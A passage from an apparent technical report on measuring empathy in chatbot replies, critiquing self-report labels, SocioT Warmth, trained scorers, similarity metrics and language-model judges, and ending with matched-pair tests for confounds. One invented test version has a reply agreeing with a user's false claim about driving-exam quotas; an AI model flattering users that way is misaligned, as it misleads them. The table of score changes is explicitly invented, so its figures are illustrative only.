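Predicting the self-reports is also hard. On the 2024 test set, the predictions of earlier trained models correlated with the writers' ratings at between 0.29 and 0.63. Hasan and colleagues' model reached 0.648 in the best of five training runs with the same settings, and 0.548 in the median run. The test set has only 83 essays, so the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.50 to 0.76, and a lead of 0.02 over the previous best is only weak evidence that their model is better.

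Anyone who combines the datasets also has to check for duplicates. Hasan and colleagues found that 44 of the 100 test essays from 2023 appear again in the 2024 validation data. Training a model on that validation data therefore gives it almost half the answers to the 2023 test.

#### Twenty disputed labels

Hasan and colleagues suspected that many of the self-reports were wrong, because people who are paid to answer online questionnaires may not pay attention. They had two language models, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, rate each essay on the same six feelings. In one essay, the writer's "heart just breaks" for people killed in a war, especially the children. The writer's own ratings averaged 1.0, the lowest possible, while the models gave 6.4 and 6.1. Another essay reports the facts of a mining disaster in a few flat sentences. Its writer reported 7.0, the maximum, while the models gave 1.8 and 1.7.

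Three assessors then compared the two labels for 20 essays. They chose the label that better reflected the empathy expressed in each essay, without knowing which came from a model. The majority chose the model's label for 18 of the essays.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The assessors were three of the paper's co-authors. They didn't know where each score came from, but they may have preferred the models' ratings because these fitted their own idea of empathy. All three agreed in only 8 cases, each time in favour of the model. The model's label won 46 of the 60 individual votes (77%).

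The team also picked the 20 essays on which the model and the writer disagreed most. Careless answers will be much more common among them than in the whole dataset, so the result can't be extended to ordinary essays, on which the two labels differ by a point or two. The assessors judged what each essay expressed, while the writers had reported what they felt, so the writer of the flat account of the mining disaster may have been telling the truth.

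A training experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that some of the self-reports are mistaken. The team replaced some of the writers' labels with Llama 3's, trained a classifier on the resulting mix, and tested it on unaltered labels from the writers. If the replaced labels had accurately reported what people felt, replacing them should have made the classifier worse at predicting the writers' labels.

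| Labels used for training | Median correlation with writers' own ratings |
|---|---|
| Writers' labels only | 0.536 |
| Llama 3's label where the two differ by more than 4 points | 0.589 |
| Llama 3's label for every essay | 0.483 |

Replacing only the most extreme labels helped, but replacing all of them hurt. This is probably because a self-report four points away from what the essay expresses is often an error, while smaller differences contain information about the writer's feelings. The evidence is only suggestive, because each figure is the median of five runs on the same 83 essays.

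Hasan and colleagues also take the models' agreement with each other as a sign that the human labels are noisy. Llama 3 and GPT-4o had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 with each other but only 0.27 and 0.19 with the writers' own ratings. But two models that rate what an essay expresses would agree with each other, and disagree with the writers, even if every writer had answered honestly.

### SocioT Warmth

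SocioT Warmth needs no human ratings of empathy. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) introduced it in *HumT DumT*, a paper on measuring how human-like a model's language is. The metric uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that assigns a probability to any piece of text. It compares how probable a text is after a phrase that introduces a close or friendly speaker with how probable it is after a phrase that introduces a distant or hostile one:

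SocioT Warmth(text) = log [ P(text | warm speaker) / P(text | cold speaker) ]

Here P(text | warm speaker) is the probability of the text after phrases such as "My friend said", and P(text | cold speaker) is its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". A score of zero means the text is equally likely from either kind of speaker, and a higher score means warmer language.

The metric is inexpensive to run and doesn't reflect the quirks of a particular group of raters. But it measures how much a text sounds like a friend talking, and friends are often brief. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) scored eight short replies they had written themselves. "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187, while "That sounds really tough." scored 0.124. Adding an apology for what the person was going through and an offer to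 listen lowered the score to 0.091, the lowest of the eight.

Shi and colleagues suggest that for short texts without context, length may affect the score more than empathetic phrasing does. Eight invented sentences can't establish that, but a larger test in the same paper also supports it.

### The Empathy Preference Benchmark

That larger test, the Empathy Preference Benchmark, checks whether a scorer picks the same reply as people do from two answers to the same question. Shi and colleagues chose comparisons because their raters used the scale very differently but tended to agree about which reply to a question was more empathetic.

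Some of the questions are everyday ones about matters such as stress, grief or money worries. Others are verifiable, meaning they have a correct answer, though the person may also express feelings when asking. In one example, someone who has taken up gardening to cope with a hard time asks how many flowers they have planted.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar practical content. The team balanced the two for length and toned down stock phrases of apology and reassurance, so that a scorer couldn't succeed by spotting "I'm so sorry". GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the median became its human label. Nobody rated more than one reply to the same question.

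One test compares the empathetic reply with the colder reply of similar length, and the other compares it with the short neutral reply.

The differences in the matched pairs can be subtle. In one pair, someone has packed all their kitchen utensils and has no fork for their takeaway. The empathetic reply starts by expressing understanding of their frustration, and the colder one starts with "These things happen to everyone." Some readers would find the colder reply just as comforting.

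#### Training new evaluators

Shi and colleagues also used the benchmark to test four scorers of their own. They built all four by training DeBERTa, a language model in the same family as BERT, on 45,283 texts. More than half the texts come from the WASSA tasks, which later included conversations as well as essays. Most of the rest come from a collection of emotional conversations, and about 5% come from SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues' collection of ratings by chatbot users.

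The team converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by the original scale's range. A writer's rating of 4 out of 7 for their own feelings and a user's rating of 3 out of 5 for a chatbot therefore both become 0.5. Combining the datasets this way gives the scorers far more data than any one dataset could, but it treats the writer's feelings and the recipient's experience as the same quantity.

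The first scorer is a classifier that sorts texts into five bins, numbered 0 to 4. It outputs a probability for each bin, and the final score is the probability-weighted average of the bin numbers, divided by 4:

score = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄) / 4

If the classifier gives a reply a 60% chance of belonging in bin 3 and a 40% chance of belonging in bin 4, the score is (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4) / 4 = 0.85. The second scorer predicts the rating by regression. The third does too, but its training adds a penalty when it fails to score a more empathetic version of a reply above the original, or the original above a less empathetic version. The fourth is trained like the third, but with the labels limited to a narrower range, from 0.2 to 0.8.

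On held-out texts from much the same datasets, the classifier and the plain regression both correlated with the labels at 0.82. The ranking penalty lowered this to 0.69, and the narrower range lowered it further to 0.61. Judging by the overlap Hasan and colleagues found, the held-out texts include 208 WASSA essays from 2023 that also appear in the 2024 training data. These essays are less than 3% of the held-out texts, so they can't have raised the correlations much.

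#### The results

The table gives the share of pairs on which each scorer agreed with people. Shi and colleagues report the average of the two tests as the overall result.

| Scorer | Similar length | Against short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| Regression with ranking penalty | 58.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Regression | 58.3% | 97.0% | 77.7% |
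| Five-bin classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| Regression with ranking penalty and narrower range | 55.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

SocioT Warmth's scores matched human judgements on an average of 31% of pairs, but they did worse than chance on only one of the two tests. In the test against short neutral replies, they matched on fewer than 12% of pairs because the terse reply nearly always scored higher. The "Just OK." example suggested this failure, and this test shows it on real questions with human ratings. A developer who used SocioT Warmth to compare a talkative chatbot with a terse one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

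SocioT Warmth agreed with people on about half of the pairs of similar length. Shi and colleagues count near-ties as disagreements in this test, so every scorer is marked wrong on pairs that people rated about equally. If people's ratings tied on 20% of the pairs, a coin toss would score 40% and a perfect scorer 80%. Ties must be fairly common, because each label is the median of three to five ratings on a five-point scale. SocioT Warmth may therefore be slightly better than chance on these pairs, and the other scorers, at 55% to 61%, may be further above chance than they appear.

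The human ordering of these pairs is also noisy because different people rated the two replies in each pair. The order can reverse if a strict rater scored the better reply and a generous rater scored the worse one.

The averages of 78% to 80% for GPT-4o and Gemini also have a weakness, because half of each comes from comparing a full reply with a much shorter one, and people nearly always rated the full reply higher. A scorer that only counted words would get almost all of these pairs right. If it did no better than SocioT Warmth on the pairs of similar length, it would still average about 75%, close to most of the serious scorers in the table. The high scores don't show that GPT-4o or Gemini relies on length, but this half of the benchmark can't rule it out.

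GPT-4o also wrote both replies in the pairs of similar length, so it might have had an advantage in recognising the one written to be empathetic. But Gemini did slightly better, so there is no sign of a large advantage.

#### Subtle differences

Shi and colleagues conclude that general models are reliable on large differences in empathy but less so on subtle ones, where a classifier trained for the purpose can make finer distinctions. The claim about general models is well supported, even allowing for ties, because both models scored about 40 points lower on the test of subtle differences than on the test of large ones.

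The evidence for the second part is weak. Judging by the percentages, each test had about 300 pairs, so the five-bin classifier's lead over Gemini on the subtle pairs was only three pairs. On the verifiable questions alone, it led GPT-4o by 75% to 71%, or about four pairs out of 100. Differences this small could disappear with another set of questions. The classifier also did worse than both general models when the difference within a pair was obvious.

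Every scorer did better on subtle pairs from the verifiable questions than on those from the everyday questions. An expression of feeling stands out more in an answer to an arithmetic problem than in a reply about grief, where even the colder version has to discuss the person's situation. The everyday questions are closer to emotional support, and agreement on their subtle pairs was only 50% to 55% for GPT-4o, Gemini and the trained scorers.

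A scorer that chooses the right reply in a pair may also still get the level of the score wrong. Shi and colleagues ran their scorers on answers from three open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, before any further training, GPT-4o's average rating was about 3.6 out of 5 on the everyday questions and 1.8 on the verifiable ones. The five-bin classifier gave 0.82 and 0.84, rating the answers to verifiable questions as slightly more empathetic. The same happened with the other two models and with the plain regression.

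The answers to trivia and arithmetic questions have no human ratings, but they seem very unlikely to be as empathetic as replies to people with personal troubles. The trained scorers learned mainly from emotional conversations and essays, so these answers were unlike most of their training data. The scorers are suitable for comparing two replies to the same question, which is what the benchmark tests, but not for comparing a tutoring chatbot with a companion chatbot or setting a minimum score for both.

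### Similarity to a reference reply

Another kind of metric scores a reply by how closely it resembles a reference reply that somebody has already judged good. Word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE give a low score to "That must be awful" if the reference is "How terrible for you." BERTScore, introduced in 2020, was designed to fix this. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities.

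In *ER-EDF*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted BERTScore to measure empathy while testing a method for making voice assistants more empathetic. With this method, the assistant identifies the speaker's emotion, picks a strategy such as calming an angry person or validating a sad one, and then replies. One of their metrics, Emo-BERT, compares only words from a published list related to empathy and distress. Another, Emp-BERT, compares all the words but uses a language model trained to recognise emotions.

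They also built a marker-based scorer, the Empathy-Concern Index, which doesn't need a reference reply. It uses a list of words, each with one weight for empathy (concern for the other person) and one for distress (the speaker's own discomfort). The index subtracts the distress weight from the empathy weight for each listed word in the reply, adds up the differences, and divides by the reply's total number of words. A ten-word reply with one listed word, weighted 0.8 for empathy and 0.3 for distress, would score 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. The index also lowers the score if the reply is repetitive, too long or out of context.

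To validate the metrics, the team had people choose the more empathetically appropriate of two replies.

| Metric | Agreement with people's choices | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Emo-BERT | 75.5% | 0.22 |
| Emp-BERT | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| Empathy-Concern Index | 68.5% | 0.04 |

Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation, measures here whether people were more likely to choose a reply the further ahead it was on the metric. Jin and colleagues say that agreement above 68% confirms that all three metrics are valid stand-ins for human judgement. The correlations don't support that conclusion, least of all for the Empathy-Concern Index, whose correlation is close to zero.

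A metric can often agree with people but correlate weakly with their judgements when people nearly always choose the same system. In the main human evaluation, people preferred the new method's replies to the ordinary ones about 80% of the time. If the validation used the same comparisons, a rule that ignored the text and always chose the new method would agree with people on about 80% of them, more than any of the three metrics did. A metric that chose the new method in a random 85% of pairs would agree with people on about 71%.

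Emo-BERT's scores seem to match human judgements of empathy to some extent. Their tau-b of 0.22 is weak but not negligible, because tau-b can't go above about 0.57 when people choose between only two options and split 80 to 20. The scores might help in comparing two systems over many conversations, but for deciding which of two particular replies is more empathetic, they add little to knowing which system wrote each one.

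The metrics can also disagree about which system is best. On one of the two datasets, made up of acted conversations, an older system called BLSP-Emo ranked first of all the systems on Emp-BERT score and last on the Empathy-Concern Index.

Any metric of this kind also depends on its reference replies. Jin and colleagues had a language model write theirs because the original lines in the dialogues, some of them from the sitcom *Friends*, were often unsympathetic. People preferred the new lines in 84% to 88% of comparisons. But there are many good ways to answer someone who is upset. If the reference offers comfort and a chatbot asks a gentle question instead, the chatbot will get a low score for a reply that the person might have preferred.

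## Testing a language model as the judge of empathy

A language-model judge can read a whole conversation, and a developer can tell it in words what to look for, so it might avoid the worst errors of the trained classifiers. The most detailed test of such a judge on empathy is the study by Kumar and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Northwestern University claimed in its announcement, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), that models judge empathy in text almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That claim holds for only some of the study's questions.

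### Four frameworks, 21 questions

The team took 50 conversations from each of four collections, and each collection came with its own rating framework.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between paid strangers, one of whom describes an upsetting situation | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 3 | 0 to 2 |
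| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | 9 | 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which a person supports a simulated partner with a work problem | 6 | 1 to 5 |

Three experts each gave 1,050 ratings, answering every question for every conversation. The experts, all co-authors of the paper, are two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Crowdworkers' ratings came from the original datasets, except for Lend an Ear, where the team recruited new raters. The number of crowdworkers per conversation ranged from one for EPITOME to as many as 11 for Lend an Ear.

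The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each received written guidance on empathic communication, three example conversations with experts' scores, and the question to answer. The three models' scores agreed fairly well (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60), so the team used only Gemini for the main results.

The preprint measures agreement with quadratically weighted kappa. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. For crowdworkers and the experts' median rating, the preprint gives a median of 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. The 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 looks like an error.

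### Questions the judge answers well and badly

These medians hide large differences between questions. The table shows nine of the 21.

| Question | Expert pairs | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
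| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The experts agreed most when they could point to the words that settled the answer, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less on whether a reply showed understanding, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to unclear definitions and to having to guess what a supporter meant.

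Gemini tended to agree more closely with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions). Matthew Groh, a co-author, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

The last two rows don't fit this rule. On the single overall empathy question, the experts agreed reasonably well with each other, but Gemini did not agree with them. This should worry anyone whose judge gives one empathy score, as many judges do. Gemini agreed with the experts much more when the team asked about specific behaviours.

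#### Dismissing emotions

Gemini's kappa was lowest for dismissal, which is probably the behaviour a monitor most needs to catch. The other models did no better. In the paper's supplement, which tests all three judges with two styles of prompt, every kappa for this question is between 0.05 and 0.14. They all rated the same 50 conversations, though, so another set might give a better result.

The experts marked one reply, which began "Yea, we all wish things were different", as dismissive. They objected that it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker also called it dismissive, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

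The judge's instructions may have made such replies harder to recognise. They include a model answer that normalises a person's hesitation with the words "We all need help sometimes". Given this as an example of good support, the judge may be less likely to fault "we all wish things were different". Length may matter too, because the Lend an Ear conversations have a median of 13 turns and the judge can miss one dismissive line in an otherwise friendly chat.

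### Is the judge as good as an expert?

Kappas of 0.60 for Gemini and 0.58 for the experts are not enough to conclude that the two are equally good, because the team compared Gemini with the median of three experts, and the experts with one another. The median is a steadier reference than one expert's ratings, so Gemini had an advantage.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If kappa behaves like a correlation and any two experts agree at r, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the average of the three at about

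r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

With r = 0.58, another expert would probably have reached 0.58 / √0.72 = 0.68, which is higher than Gemini's 0.60. By the same formula, Gemini's agreement with one expert at a time would be about 0.60 × √0.72 = 0.51, compared with 0.58 between experts. That is still good for a scorer that costs almost nothing to run, and the paper's description of it as "approaching" expert reliability is about right.

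The result also depends on the model and the prompt. Readers can calculate these medians from the supplement, which lists each judge's agreement with the experts on every question.

| Judge | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Gemini's 0.53 came from the same style of prompt that produced 0.60 in the main results. With 50 conversations per question, simply running the test again could produce a difference of this size. A kappa of 0.60 for one question has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.4 to 0.75.

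The 21 questions also overlap, so they amount to fewer than 21 separate tests. The Perceived Empathy framework supplies nine of the 21 values behind each median, but the experts' answers to eight of its nine questions were almost redundant, because the answers to the other questions predicted at least 90% of the variation in each. For example, it has separate questions on whether a reply would make someone feel "validated", "affirmed" or "accepted", which mean nearly the same thing.

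Comparing the judge with individual people avoids the advantage it gets from being compared with a panel. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions* makes this comparison for answers to questions about eye care. On empathy, the judge's weighted kappa was 0.80 with a senior ophthalmologist and 0.74 with a trainee, while the two doctors' kappa with each other was 0.65. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, even in a fair comparison. But neither doctor took part as an expert on empathy, and answering questions about eye care is very different from talking with someone in distress.

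The ceiling might also be higher than 0.58, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a conservative lower bound. They gave the experts only a brief overview of each framework, whereas communication researchers usually train raters until they agree. Better-trained experts would set a harder standard for the judge to meet, although clearer definitions would probably help the judge too.

### The case against F1

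Many studies of language-model judges treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and report F1. Kumar and colleagues argue that F1 is misleading for ratings like these.

One problem with F1 is that it ignores near misses. If the experts gave a 6, a 5 counts as just as wrong as a 1. Exact matches are harder on a longer scale, so the experts' F1 scores averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME, which has three levels, but only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. By weighted kappa, the experts agreed at least as well on Perceived Empathy as on EPITOME.

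Researchers can avoid this by splitting the scale in two, but the result then depends on where they split it. The F1 between one expert and the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted was 16.4 when the exact rating had to match. With the scale split in two, it ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the threshold. If only a rating of 1 counts as "not accepted", nearly every reply counts as "accepted", and almost any two raters will appear to agree. The weighted kappa between the crowd and the experts on this question was 0.18.

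This is a strong case against using F1 to summarise a rating scale. The case is weaker when a developer will act on a threshold, such as by sending every reply rated below 3 to a human reviewer. The developer then needs to know how many bad replies the judge misses at that threshold, and weighted kappa doesn't measure that.

### Crowdworkers and the people seeking support

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong signs of understanding in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found them in 20%. One reply included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowdworker rated it a strong exploration, but the experts called it weak because it was superficial and left the person to find support elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay readers give credit for good intentions.

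Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did on 18 questions, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd. Gemini was given examples scored by experts, so it could learn how strict to be. The crowd's guidance ranged from up to an hour of training for EPITOME to examples of each behaviour for Lend an Ear. The crowd's leniency also lowers its weighted kappa, even where crowdworkers ranked the replies in the same order as the experts.

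On six of the Perceived Empathy questions, support-seekers' own ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that this closer agreement may be artificial, because support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have been lenient out of politeness.

The crowd's weighted kappa of 0.33 reflects some agreement about which replies were better, not only a shared tendency to rate high. If two groups both rate high but their ratings are otherwise unrelated, weighted kappa is about zero.

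A difference in generosity could explain why the experts did so badly, however. Suppose the experts' ratings tracked the support-seekers' as well as the crowd's did but averaged two points lower, and ratings in both groups had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Kappa would then fall from 0.33 to 0.14. A rank correlation would help to show whether the experts ordered the replies as well as the crowd did and were only stricter.

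The comparison with support-seekers didn't include the models. But on the same six questions, Gemini's kappas were 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts and only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd. Gemini is a substitute for expert raters, and a developer who wants to know whether users feel understood shouldn't assume that its ratings will match the users' own.

### Two checks on counselling text

Hu, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on material closer to therapy. In *Beyond Empathy*, they trained a counselling model, PsyLLM, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare it with six other systems. To check Gemini's scores, they had experts with clinical training rate 500 of the replies using the same rubric. The rank correlation between Gemini's scores and the experts' was 0.59 for "empathy and insight", which covers recognising both emotions and unmet needs, and 0.44 for safety.

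The correlation of 0.59 covers replies from systems of very different quality. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experts' average score for empathy and insight was between 0.12 and 0.32 for the four weakest systems and between 0.85 and 0.99 for the three strongest. Much of the correlation comes from telling these two groups apart. The judge probably agrees less with the experts on replies of similar quality, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between two good systems.

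The judge was also too harsh on some of the weak systems. It gave three of them averages below 0.02, so nearly all their replies got a zero, while the experts saw at least some empathy in them. The judges on MentalAlign-70k were too lenient instead, so a developer can't assume that a judge will always err on the generous side.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of real therapy sessions. The model scored the three EPITOME mechanisms and reflection, which means restating or building on what the client has said. For each measure, three students with some background in psychology rated 50 of the therapists' remarks after a training workshop.

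| Measure | Students with one another (ICC) | Judge and students (ICC) | Judge and students (Pearson's r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Interpretation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Exploration | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

These ICCs look better than Kumar and colleagues' kappas, but the two aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues report how reliable an average of several ratings is, which is always higher than the reliability of one rating. For k raters, the figure for a single rater is

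single-rater ICC = ICC / (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

For the three students, the 0.63 for emotional reaction becomes 0.37, and the 0.83 for exploration becomes 0.61. So individual students agreed with one another about as well as Kumar and colleagues' experts did on their harder questions.

The choice of remarks probably raised the ICC too. The team picked them so that each label was well represented, but in an ordinary session many of a therapist's remarks may contain no empathy, which would lower the ICC. The published intervals (0.69 to 0.80 for interpretation, for example) are also about half as wide as 50 remarks would normally give.

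Newer models did better with the same prompts. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, a preprint of the study by Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), gives the average ICC across the three EPITOME mechanisms for six judges. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, at 0.70. The other five, all tested in June 2026, ranged from 0.77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

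Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on the prompts than on the vendor. That is roughly true of the overall averages, but the best judge for one measure can be the worst for another. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second of the six on empathy and last on rapport, the bond between therapist and client. Passing a test on one measure is therefore no evidence that a judge can score another accurately. The team also warns that a judge that agrees with trained students may not agree with clinicians, and recommends the scores for large-scale research rather than clinical guidance.

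### Setting up a judge

#### The rubric

Each question in a good rubric covers one behaviour, and each score level is defined by what appears in the text. "Does the reply ask about feelings or experiences that the person hasn't mentioned?" is a better question than "How empathetic is this reply?", which leaves the judge to choose a definition of empathy.

Extra detail in a judge's instructions is useful if it helps the judge to decide between scores, such as a 1 and a 2. Studies seem to disagree on how much detail to include, but they tested different kinds. Chen and colleagues found that simplifying the wording of their definitions reduced noise more than elaborating it did. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study in which four older models rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text-based sessions. Detailed guidelines that tied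 each score to specific behaviour raised the models' average correlation with human ratings by about 24%.

The rubric should also ask for evidence before the score. Chen and colleagues had the judge write up to 70 words citing phrases from the therapist's remark, and found that citing specific cues made its scores more consistent. This doesn't help every model. In Kumar and colleagues' supplement, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the medians for Claude and GPT-4o but lowered Gemini's. Developers can also read the explanations to see why a score is wrong.

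Guidance can also introduce a theory of empathy that the developer didn't intend. Kumar and colleagues instruct the judge to value validation before problem-solving and to treat unsolicited advice as a fault. This fits their experts' view of good support, but a judge with the same instructions could mark down a practical answer that a user had wanted.

#### Worked examples

Scored examples show the judge how strict to be, so they should cover the whole scale, including low scores. They are most useful for distinctions the judge gets wrong. If it misjudges which replies are dismissive, a developer could pair "we all wish things were different" with a reply that mentions other people without belittling the problem, such as "Most people would be shaken by that. What has been the hardest part?" Experts should score both examples, and neither should appear in the test set.

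#### Repeated runs

A model can score the same reply differently on different occasions. Kumar and colleagues limited this by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Chen and colleagues scored every remark three times and averaged the results. Averaging also produces scores between whole numbers, which breaks some ties. A reply whose three scores differ widely is a good candidate for human review. But averaging can't remove a consistent error, such as when a model usually mistakes dismissal for reassurance.

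#### A fixed model version

When a company updates its model, the same prompt can produce different scores. A chatbot might appear to have become warmer in March only because the judge changed. Developers should therefore record the exact version and the date of access, as Chen and colleagues did, and use the same version for every comparison. When the vendor withdraws that version, they can run the replacement on the original human-rated texts and check how closely it agrees with the human ratings and how lenient it is before comparing new scores with old ones.

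#### Held-out expert ratings

A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best matches the experts will overestimate how well it works, because it beat the others partly by luck. The final test should use texts that were not used to choose the prompt. For the EPITOME mechanisms, Chen and colleagues refined their prompt on an existing set of Reddit posts and tested it on therapy transcripts. For emotions and self-disclosure, they refined the prompts on their own validation sets, so the agreement they report is probably somewhat too high.

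At least three experts should rate every test text independently. The developer can then compare the model's ratings with each expert's in turn, as in the Alternative Annotator Test, so that the panel gives the model no advantage.

The developer should make this comparison separately for each question and use the judge only for the questions on which it passes. Given Kumar and colleagues' results, the developer would probably let Gemini count exploring questions and pieces of advice, while people continued to look for dismissive replies. To get enough dismissive replies for the test, the developer could add some from conversations that users complained about.

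## Finding out what else raises the score

An automated score can match human judgements for the wrong reason. For example, it may rise with length in a test set where the warmer replies are also longer. The best-known comparison of chatbots with doctors shows how easily this could happen.

### Physicians, ChatGPT and length

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and rated 45.1% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

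The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The chatbot's answer was almost always longer, so a program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the professionals' preference nearly 79% of the time, which would look like a respectable result for a language-model judge.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the raters, who were also co-authors, may have mistaken length for empathy. The chatbot's share of the preferences fell to 71.4% against physicians' answers of above-median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Length, or something that may go with it, such as the physician taking more care, therefore seems to explain part of the chatbot's lead. But the longest quarter begins at only 62 words, so most of those answers were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's.

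Later studies have mostly repeated the result. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, covers eight studies of empathy, including this one. Model-written answers were generally rated at least as empathetic as physicians' answers, though one study found no significant difference.

Some later work suggests that very short answers do come across as cold. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers about weight-loss surgery. On a length scale where 3 was ideal, they gave the physicians' answers 2.4 and the model's 3.4, and they found the model's more empathetic. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, longer answers from clinicians got higher satisfaction ratings, but the length of the AI answers made no significant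 difference. The clinicians' answers averaged about 250 characters and the AI's about 1,470, so extra words may help only until an answer is long enough. This finding concerns satisfaction rather than empathy.

### Building matched pairs

Physicians' and chatbots' answers differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. To measure the effect of a single feature, researchers can use a matched pair, which is two replies to the same message that differ only in that feature.

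Suppose driving examiners have no quota of people to fail, and a user writes: "I failed my driving test again today. I stalled at a roundabout with the examiner watching, then cried in the car park. They have to fail a quota of people every day, so I never had a chance." A developer could write one reply and then vary it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| A. Original | "Stalling at a roundabout with the examiner watching must have been awful. Examiners don't have a quota to fill. You could talk it over with your instructor." |
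| B. Longer | A, followed by "Driving tests happen at official test centres." |
| C. Stock opening | "I'm so sorry you're going through this." followed by A |
| D. Generic | A, but beginning "Going through something as difficult as this today must have been awful." |
| E. Agrees with the false claim | A, but with "Examiners do have a quota to fill." |
| F. Stated author | A, once with the label "written by a counsellor" and once with "written by an AI" |

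The additions in B and C are both seven words long, so comparing C with B separates the effect of the stock phrase from that of length. The opening sentences of A and D also have the same number of words.

Before running the scorer, the developer should decide what ought to happen to the score. It's also worth having people rate the same versions, with nobody seeing more than one version of a reply. The table shows invented average changes on a five-point empathy scale for 50 messages tested this way.

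| Comparison | What should happen | Scorer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| B instead of A (filler) | No change | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| C instead of B (stock opening) | A small rise at most | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| D instead of A (generic) | A clear fall | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| E instead of A (false claim) | No rise | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| F, "AI" instead of "counsellor" | No change | 0.0 | −0.3 |

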